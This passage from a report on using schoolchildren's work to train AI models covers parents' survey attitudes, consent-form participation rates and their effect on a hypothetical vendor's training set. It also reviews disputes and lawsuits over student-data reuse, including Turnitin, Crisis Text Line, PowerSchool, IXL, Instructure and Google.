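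| Survation, reported by NEU | 1,251 UK parents | Who should have most weight in decisions about AI in education? | Educators 38%, government 18%, education companies 7% |

None of these questions mentions training. An assignment "shared with AI" might go to a chatbot for comments or into a training set, and a parent could accept one use and reject the other. The May question is also about being told, which is a weaker protection than being able to refuse. The 87 percent who favor notice may not all want an opt-in rule.

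Most participants in the English workshops would share schoolwork, while most American parents in the PDK poll would not give AI access to student data. This difference may come mostly from how people were consulted and have little to do with nationality. The poll question covered grades and personal information and offered no safeguards, whereas workshop participants considered schoolwork separately from identifying details and spent hours on the reasons for using it. A better poll would describe one use of a child's essays to every respondent, but randomly vary whether the essays were anonymous, whether the model served only the child's school, and who kept the profit. Comparing the groups' answers would show how much each condition mattered.

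Surveys have asked teachers and older students fewer questions on this subject. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports on surveys by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, of 806 teachers and 1,018 parents for grades 6 to 12, and 1,030 high school students. Teachers who relied more on AI for school work were more likely to say that their school had suffered a large data breach, according to K-12 Dive. Schools that use more AI may use more technology of every kind, so this does not show that AI caused the breaches. But parents have reason to consider breaches as well as training, because a vendor that keeps essays for training has more student data that a breach could expose.

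### Where attitudes and behaviour differ

The English participants often shared personal information online despite worrying about privacy. They said that the benefits were immediate, whereas a data breach seemed abstract and remote. Some parents felt resigned to it.

Similarly, 62 educators in the survey by Kelso and colleagues kept using apps they did not trust, often because they depended on them or saw no alternative. Of the 107 who had received formal warnings for using unapproved software, only 33 changed their behaviour. Some of the pressure comes from system administrators, since seven of the 21 in a companion survey had recommended such tools themselves.

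The educators' reasons suggest that people do mind, though a company might conclude otherwise. Parents often have even less choice than educators about a school's software.

Parents may also overstate how much they would take part. In the National Parents Union survey from February, 79 percent wanted to be involved in decisions about AI at their child's school, but half of those said they needed more information first. Only 30 percent said the school had asked parents for input, so it is hard to know how many would take part if asked.

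### How many families say yes

Consent forms measure behaviour more directly than surveys do, but most of the evidence from them comes from research in schools, not from companies seeking training data. The mathematics and ninth-grade programming classes described earlier are too small to support a general estimate.

Health researchers have more experience with consent forms because they often survey pupils about smoking and drugs. They commonly report that around 30 to 60 percent of pupils take part under opt-in rules, while participation under opt-out rules is usually above 90 percent. Reminders and phone calls can raise the opt-in figure considerably, which suggests that many forms are missing because families forgot them, not because they refused.

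Pupils left out under opt-in rules tend to have lower grades and come from poorer or minority families, and they are more likely to smoke or use drugs. For a writing model, losing pupils with lower grades may matter most, since they are the ones who need the feedback.

A signature also does not show that a parent understood the form. After hours of explanation, some participants in the English workshops were still confused about how a model would learn from pupils' work. A parent with a one-page form would probably understand less. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* reports an experiment with 543 university students, in which 98 percent missed a clause in an invented social network's terms that required them to give up their first-born child. The result shows that people can agree to terms without knowing what they contain, although these terms were much longer than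 a school form and the participants were not parents.

### What these rates would do to 2,000 students

The table applies three kinds of rate to the invented vendor's students: the range from health research, the rate in the ninth-grade class and an assumed opt-out rate of 95 percent.

| Rule and response | Students included | Essays | Students left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in, 30% agree | 600 | 6,000 | 1,400 |
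| Opt-in, 60% agree | 1,200 | 12,000 | 800 |
| Opt-in, 11 in 15 agree | 1,467 | 14,670 | 533 |
| Opt-out, 95% remain | 1,900 | 19,000 | 100 |

Even at the lowest rate, the vendor would have enough essays to try fine-tuning. The programming-feedback project described earlier used less than a third as many examples. So the vendor could not easily argue that opt-in consent makes the project impossible, although training on fewer essays might produce a worse model.

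A low response would keep 1,400 students out of the model, but each remaining student would supply one part in 600 of the training data instead of one in 2,000. Smaller training sets tended to increase memorization in the experiments, so the families who agreed might face a somewhat higher privacy risk than the vendor had described to them. The vendor should run its privacy tests on the data it has consent to use.

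If some groups of parents return the consent form less often than others, their children's writing will be underrepresented in the training set. Suppose 400 of 2,000 students speak another language at home, and 30 percent of their parents return the form, compared with 60 percent of the other parents. The vendor would get writing from 120 students in the first group and 960 in the second. The first group's share would fall from 20 percent of the students to 11 percent of those in the training set.

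Opt-out consent avoids most of this loss but may include many children whose parents object. If the PDK result applied to these families and to training, about 1,400 students would have parents opposed to the plan. At 95 percent participation, only 100 students would be opted out, so the model would be trained on data from at least 1,300 children against their parents' wishes. However, the PDK question was about access rather than training, and the English workshops suggest that many parents would accept anonymous use. Schools could not tell from a high opt-out participation rate whether many parents accepted the plan or objected to it.

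The district could avoid guessing by asking every family to answer yes or no on a form they already have to return, such as the enrolment form. It could add two short questions to check parents' understanding, for example whether the vendor may sell the finished model and whether a child can still use the software after a refusal. If many parents who ticked "yes" got these questions wrong, the district would need to explain the plan again before counting their answers as consent.

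## Cases of disputed reuse

Audits and privacy policies rarely reveal whether a company has trained a model on children's work, so much of the public evidence comes from disputes. A company describes its plans to investors, a reporter uncovers a data-sharing deal, or a family sues. Some disputes establish much more than others. Turnitin and Crisis Text Line acknowledged reusing young people's writing, and the dispute was over whether the organizations had permission. In most of the recent lawsuits against school software companies, the company denies the families' account and no court has ruled on it.

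### Turnitin's archive of student papers

Turnitin checks students' papers for plagiarism by comparing them with web pages, published work and papers other students submitted earlier. If the school agrees, it also adds each new paper to its archive and checks later papers against it. Students' work therefore improves a commercial product that other schools pay for, much as it would if a vendor trained a model on it.

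Four high school students in Virginia and Arizona sued Turnitin's owner at the time, iParadigms, for copyright infringement. Their schools gave a zero to anyone who did not submit work through the site. The students had to click "I Agree" to use it, but some wrote on their papers that they did not consent to archiving. In its defense, iParadigms cited the students' click and fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission.

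In 2008, a federal trial court ruled that Turnitin's terms bound the students who had submitted papers and that its archiving of those papers was fair use. The students were minors, but the court held that they could not take the benefits of an agreement and reject its conditions. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the result on fair use grounds. Turnitin had copied whole papers for profit, but it used them to detect copying, which was quite different from the students' purpose, and the archive did not compete with the papers in any market.

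A vendor could cite this decision to argue that a company may keep an essay over the student's objection if it uses the essay for something new. But the decision was about copyright and did not settle whether privacy law allowed the archive. Unlike an archive, a generative model also writes new text. The vendor could say that its model learns only general patterns, but a family could reply that the model might reproduce memorized passages of a child's essay.

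Turnitin launched an AI-writing detector in 2023 and has described it as trained on authentic academic writing. If that writing came from Turnitin's archive, papers that students handed in for plagiarism checks helped train a model that schools use to judge other students.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit, offers counselling by text message, and many of its users are under 18. Of the cases in this section, it raises the consent question closest to that of model training, although it is not school software. In January 2022, Politico reported that the helpline had shared anonymized conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had created. Loris used what it learned from them to develop software that helps customer-service staff handle difficult conversations. The helpline owned part of Loris and stood to share in its revenue.

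Crisis Text Line said that people had agreed to its terms of service, which it linked to in its first reply, and that it had removed identifying details before sharing the data. Critics objected that someone considering suicide can't be expected to study a legal document. A few days after the report, the helpline ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. danah boyd, a technology researcher on its board who had supported the sharing, wrote publicly that she had been wrong.

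No court ruled on whether the sharing was lawful, so whether this kind of consent is valid remains unsettled. The case does show that people may give little weight to a linked document once they learn what it permitted. A pupil who has to log in to finish an assignment is under much less pressure than someone in a crisis, but also has little reason or opportunity to read the terms.

### inBloom and Instructure's plans

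inBloom began in 2011 as the Shared Learning Collaborative, with about $100 million from the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. It wanted to combine records that US districts kept in separate systems, so that schools could connect new teaching software more easily. The database had room for several hundred kinds of information about each student, including disabilities and disciplinary records.

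inBloom relied on FERPA's school official exception, so it did not ask parents for consent. It said that districts would decide who could see their records and that it would not sell them. Parents objected to the amount of data, the outside companies involved and the lack of an opt-out. In early 2014, a New York judge rejected a lawsuit by parents, but the state legislature then stopped the state from sharing student data with inBloom. Other states had already withdrawn, and inBloom announced in April that it would close.

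No misuse of a child's record came to light before inBloom closed, and AI training was not yet the issue. Families could fight inBloom partly because it was a public program that needed state officials' support. A vendor can train a model on essays it already holds without that support, and parents may never hear about the training.

Instructure makes the learning platform Canvas. In 2019, its chief executive, Dan Goldsmith, told investors that the company had the world's most comprehensive database on education and was uniquely placed to build algorithms and predictive models from it. The project, called DIG, was meant to help identify students who might struggle and suggest what to do. Academics and students objected, especially after the investment firm Thoma Bravo agreed to buy Instructure for about $2 billion later that year. Instructure replied that schools and universities still owned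 their data.

Goldsmith's remarks are good evidence that Instructure saw commercial value in training on Canvas data. But executives often tell investors about products that never appear, so the remarks are weak evidence of what the company did. It is unclear which models, if any, it later trained on children's work.

### Lawsuits that allege model training

Families have filed at least ten lawsuits over student data and school technology since 2023. Most are proposed class actions, in which a few people ask a judge to let them sue on behalf of millions. The early rulings usually concern a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true and decides whether the conduct described would break the law, so the ruling does not establish whether the company did what it is accused of.

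The most direct claim about training concerns ChatGPT rather than school software. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports a suit filed in a California federal court in October 2026. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young ChatGPT users without valid consent and trained its language models on it.

OpenAI's published policy has long allowed it to train on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opts out. The two sides may therefore disagree more about whether a child can consent to this training than about whether it happens. The case could also matter to schools, because pupils and teachers sometimes use personal accounts for schoolwork.

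In *Cherkin v. PowerSchool*, filed in May 2024, families also object to commercial uses of student data, including AI training. PowerSchool sells record-keeping and learning software that, by its own account, 90 of the 100 largest US school districts use. According to ParentMap's *Seattle Mom Sues PowerSchool Over Student Data Privacy in Schoology, Naviance Platforms*, the families say the company sells student data to more than 100 partners and sells predictions about children's futures. PowerSchool calls the claims unfounded and told ParentMap that it acts solely as a data processor for schools and districts.

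In March 2025, Judge James Donato allowed the main privacy claims to proceed, along with a claim for unjust enrichment, which seeks to recover what a company gained unfairly. He dismissed claims of deceit, unfair competition and larceny, but let the families revise them. According to Local News Matters, his ruling was about collecting and using student data for profit in general. It did not decide whether training a model on that data would be lawful.

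### Lawsuits about collection and sharing

In the 2025 case against Instructure, parents alleged that the company collected far more data than schools traditionally keep and shared it with other businesses. National Law Review's *EdTech and Privacy of Student Information* lists essays, research reports and creative writing among the material. The parents argued that nobody could give informed consent when Instructure had spread the description of its data practices over 19 policies. They also objected to a data feed that let outside developers see, for example, how long a child took to finish a test.

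Instructure responded that its products use data "only to deliver our services to customers", according to The Recorder's *Kirkland Secures First Dismissal of Children's Privacy Case in EdTech Industry* (2025). That is a much narrower use of data than its former chief executive described planning in 2019. Both statements could be true, because the company may have abandoned the plan or may regard predictive features as part of its service. A judge dismissed the case in August 2025 without deciding between these possibilities.

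A similar case against Renaissance Learning, which sells reading and mathematics tests, also failed when the court dismissed it in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Renaissance Learning Sued Over Info Collection From K-12 Kids* (2025) reports that a mother accused the company of building its business on billions of "real world data points" from students. The reported claims concerned collecting and disclosing data, although the quoted phrase could also describe a training set. Curriculum Associates also faces a suit over i-Ready, its reading and mathematics software.

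Four students in Spokane sued Microsoft in August 2026, alleging that it collects and profits from personal data through its work with schools (Law360's *Microsoft Harvests K-12 Student Data, Class Action Claims*). In November, Microsoft asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that federal law overrides some of the claims and that the students had no reasonable expectation of privacy (Law360's *Microsoft Says Students' Data-Mining Allegations Fall Short*). The products at issue include Microsoft 365. Microsoft signed an AI training ban in September, but the ban leaves out much of that product.

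In one of two cases Google faces, from 2025, parents object to what it collects through Chromebooks and Workspace for Education. Government Technology reports that the parents say Google's Gemini AI model is among the products that gather children's names and locations and the content they create. Google says schools gave the necessary consent.

### A lawsuit about AI features

The second case against Google, filed on December 1, 2026, concerns AI's effects on children rather than Google's use of their data. ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reports that parents from eight states want a court to order Google to remove Gemini from its education products and are not seeking money. Weeks earlier, Google had said that students could use its search engine in class only if their school system also accepted its AI.

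The lawyers' announcement, Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), lists privacy among many alleged harms but contains no claim that Google trains models on students' work. Google replied that it gives schools control over their classroom technology and would review the claims.

In a letter asking for an investigation, three members of Congress wrote that Google was "continuing to refine" its Guided Learning tool and was treating students as guinea pigs. A company can refine a product by testing new instructions or changing its design, so this claim does not show that Google trained a model on students' conversations.

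The table gives the latest step found in each of the main cases.

| Case and year filed | What the families allege | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| *Q.J.* v. PowerSchool and Chicago's school board, 2023 | Collection and sharing | Most claims survived in August 2025 |
| *Cherkin* v. PowerSchool, 2024 | Collection, sale and AI training | Privacy claims survived in March 2025 |
| *Shanahan* v. IXL, 2024 | Collection and sale | Returned to the trial court in April 2026 |
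| Instructure, 2025 | Collection and sharing | Dismissed in August 2025; parents planned to appeal |
| Google, 2025 | Collection and use | Google asked for dismissal in July 2025 |
| Renaissance, 2025 | Collection and disclosure | Dismissed in February 2026 |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Collection for profit | Microsoft asked for dismissal in November 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Training on children's chats | Filed in October 2026 |
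| Google, 2026 | Harm from AI features | Filed in December 2026 |

### Does a school's agreement bind parents?

Three mothers in Kansas sued IXL, a company that sells practice exercises to schools, for collecting and profiting from their children's data without consent. IXL wanted to move the dispute to arbitration, a private process that would also have prevented a class action. The mothers had never signed anything, but IXL argued that their school districts had agreed on their behalf by accepting terms that required arbitration.

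In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc.* (2024), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected IXL's reading of COPPA. She pointed out that it would let schools sign away the rights of children under 13 but not those of older students, although Congress passed the law to protect younger children. The FTC also opposed IXL in the case.

In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit agreed in *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc.* that the schools were not the parents' agents. IXL had relied on a sentence in its terms in which a school promised that it had authority to consent for parents. Under California law, a company cannot prove that someone is an agent from that person's statements alone. The parents themselves must have given the authority. The sentence also covered only consent to data collection, which is different from giving up the right to go to court.

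The same distinction might help parents who object to model training. A school that lets a vendor collect essays for feedback has not obviously agreed to other uses. But the ruling does not stop schools from authorizing data collection under COPPA, and later courts do not have to follow it because it is unpublished.

The second part of the decision was worse for parents. IXL argued that once the mothers knew about its terms, they accepted them by letting their children keep using the software. California law treats someone who voluntarily accepts the benefit of a deal as agreeing to its obligations. The trial judge had decided that the children's use had not been shown to be voluntary, because Kansas requires children to attend school and the software was part of the curriculum.

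The appeals court disagreed about who had the burden of proof, holding that the parents had to show they could not avoid IXL. It compared them to drivers, who must buy insurance by law but are still bound by the policy they buy. The court noted that Kansas requires children to attend school but does not require them to use IXL.

The comparison is imperfect because pupils cannot choose their mathematics program the way drivers can usually choose their insurer. The court left this argument open when it sent the case back for evidence on what each parent knew and whether the child's use was voluntary. But under the ruling, a parent who reads the terms, finds a clause on model training and keeps the child in the program may have a weaker case than one who never read them. A parent who finds such a clause should object in writing and ask the school for an alternative.

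In an earlier case, a federal judge was more willing to accept school consent. New Mexico sued Google in 2020, alleging that it used its education software to monitor children for commercial purposes without asking their parents. The judge dismissed the case that September, according to Hunton's *New Mexico AG Suit Against Google Regarding Alleged Violations of COPPA Dismissed*. ZwillGen quotes her as finding it "persuasive" that schools could act as intermediaries for consent even when a company also collected information for other commercial purposes.

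That reasoning would help a vendor that wanted one school signature to cover both feedback and training, but it conflicts with the FTC's narrower guidance on school authorization. In the 2025 case, Google again argued that a school's consent is enough (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data*, 2025). The following month, MLex (2025) reported the parents' reply that this would turn laws meant to protect children into permission for companies to take their data.

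Even valid permission to share data may not permit every use of it. In *Cherkin*, Judge Donato disagreed with PowerSchool's argument that students could not expect privacy in records that federal law lets schools give to contractors. He wrote that students can reasonably expect others to use their information for "bona fide educational purposes". Microsoft has also argued that students had no reasonable expectation of privacy, and a state court in Washington will decide whether it agrees with Judge Donato.

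### What counts as an injury?

A person who sues in a US federal court must have "standing", which requires a concrete injury. Such an injury is hard to show when a company has copied a child's essay but the family has lost no money and nobody has published the essay.

Courts have dealt with the problem mostly in cases about data breaches. Hackers obtained Illuminate Education's information on more than three million children, including grades and special-education details. The Ninth Circuit held in September 2025 that the families had not shown an injury that let them sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illuminate Education Defeats Appeal Over Breach of Student Data* (2025). The data did not include Social Security numbers or financial information, and nobody had released it.

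In March 2026, another judge let students and teachers sue over a much larger breach at PowerSchool (Bloomberg Law, *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach*, 2026). Federal courts therefore do not treat every loss of student data alike, and much depends on what was taken and what might happen to it.

Training without permission differs from a breach because the company itself chooses to use the data. Families can argue that the intrusion itself is the injury. Judge Donato accepted a version of this argument in *Cherkin*, finding that collecting children's data for profit without telling their parents could be "highly offensive to a reasonable person". A claim for unjust enrichment focuses on what the company gained rather than what the family lost. In the invented example, that gain might be the extra income the vendor earned because its model was trained on the essays.

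The Renaissance plaintiffs also claimed intrusion and unjust enrichment, but a different federal judge in California found that they had not adequately supported either claim (Bloomberg Law's *Renaissance Learning Beats Suit Over Collection of Student Data* (2026)). No court appears to have decided whether a child suffers an injury when a model is trained on the child's essay but never reveals anything about the child. Families might have a better chance in a state court, where the federal rule on standing does not apply.

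### Does the complaint show actual use?

The Instructure case failed mainly because the parents could not say what had happened to their own children's data. Much of their 82-page complaint was about the company's policies and business. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld called it "an ambitious pleading" and found no specific facts in it about the taking or use of the plaintiffs' data. He allowed them to revise most of their claims, but they chose not to. He also wrote that they could not use a lawsuit as a "fishing expedition" to find out whether Instructure had misused the data.

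This rule protects companies from having to open their files to anyone with a suspicion. But it is especially hard on families who object to model training, because the company usually holds the evidence they need to get past the first stage of a lawsuit, and they usually can't obtain it until after that stage.

In *Q.J. v. PowerSchool Holdings, LLC* (2025), a Chicago student sued PowerSchool in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. His school required him to use Naviance, a program for planning college applications. The judge described the tool at issue as code from a company called Heap that could record "every click, swipe, tap, pageview and fill". PowerSchool argued that it could not have intercepted messages that students sent to its own platform. The judge declined to dismiss the claim on that ground because the student alleged that PowerSchool had brought in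 other companies to intercept them.

A Chicago student's claims against PowerSchool for breach of contract and violations of several privacy laws survived, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chicago Student Advances PowerSchool Suit Over Data Collection* (2025). The judge dismissed the company Heap from the suit because it had too little connection to Illinois for the court to have authority over it.

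Outsiders can often detect tracking code like Heap's by examining a web page, but parents who suspected the hypothetical vendor of training a model would need other evidence. They could ask the district for its contract and any notice about AI, look for the vendor's statements to investors or customers, or rely on an employee who came forward. The planted phone numbers described earlier could also help if the district had arranged the test in advance.

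The OpenAI plaintiffs may find this stage easier because the company has said publicly that it trains on some users' conversations. Unfortunately, the rule may make companies that say nothing about training harder to challenge than those that disclose it, because disclosure gives critics the facts they need to sue. Laws that require disclosure would reduce the advantage of staying silent by making silence a violation too.

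### How far the known cases can be trusted

When a company acknowledges a practice, as Turnitin does with its archive, it is clear that the reuse happened and usually how the company justified it. A ruling on a motion to dismiss shows how one judge thinks the law applies to assumed facts. Settlements, including the FTC's orders against Edmodo and Amazon, show what a company was willing to accept to end a dispute. None of the cases described here has produced a trial verdict on whether a school software company trained a model on identifiable children's work.

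The number of these cases is not a reliable measure of how common such training is, because they come from a small group of lawyers. The Recorder describes the EdTech Law Center as the driving force behind privacy suits against school software companies, including Google, PowerSchool, Seesaw, IXL and Instructure. The center also helped bring the latest case against Google. The name Amy Warren appears among the plaintiffs in both the IXL and Renaissance cases. Class-action lawyers also have good reason to sue large companies, which have more users and can afford to pay. A small vendor that fine-tuned a model on 2,000 students' essays would be an unattractive target even if it had clearly broken the law.

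Some disputes never become public. If IXL's arbitration clause binds the parents, an arbitrator will hear their claims in private, and families bound by similar clauses elsewhere may already have gone through private arbitration. Other disputes have not had time to arise. Vendors have only recently had small open models that they can fine-tune cheaply, and parents may learn about training years after it happens, so most of these complaints describe older practices such as tracking and data sales.

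The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because people have no reason to sue over reuse that families agreed to or that used properly de-identified data, and newspapers have no reason to report it. The known cases therefore cannot show that most reuse is improper. Nor does the small number that allege training show that training is rare. A regulator could get a better estimate by choosing school vendors at random and requiring each to state under oath which models it had trained, on which records and with whose permission.
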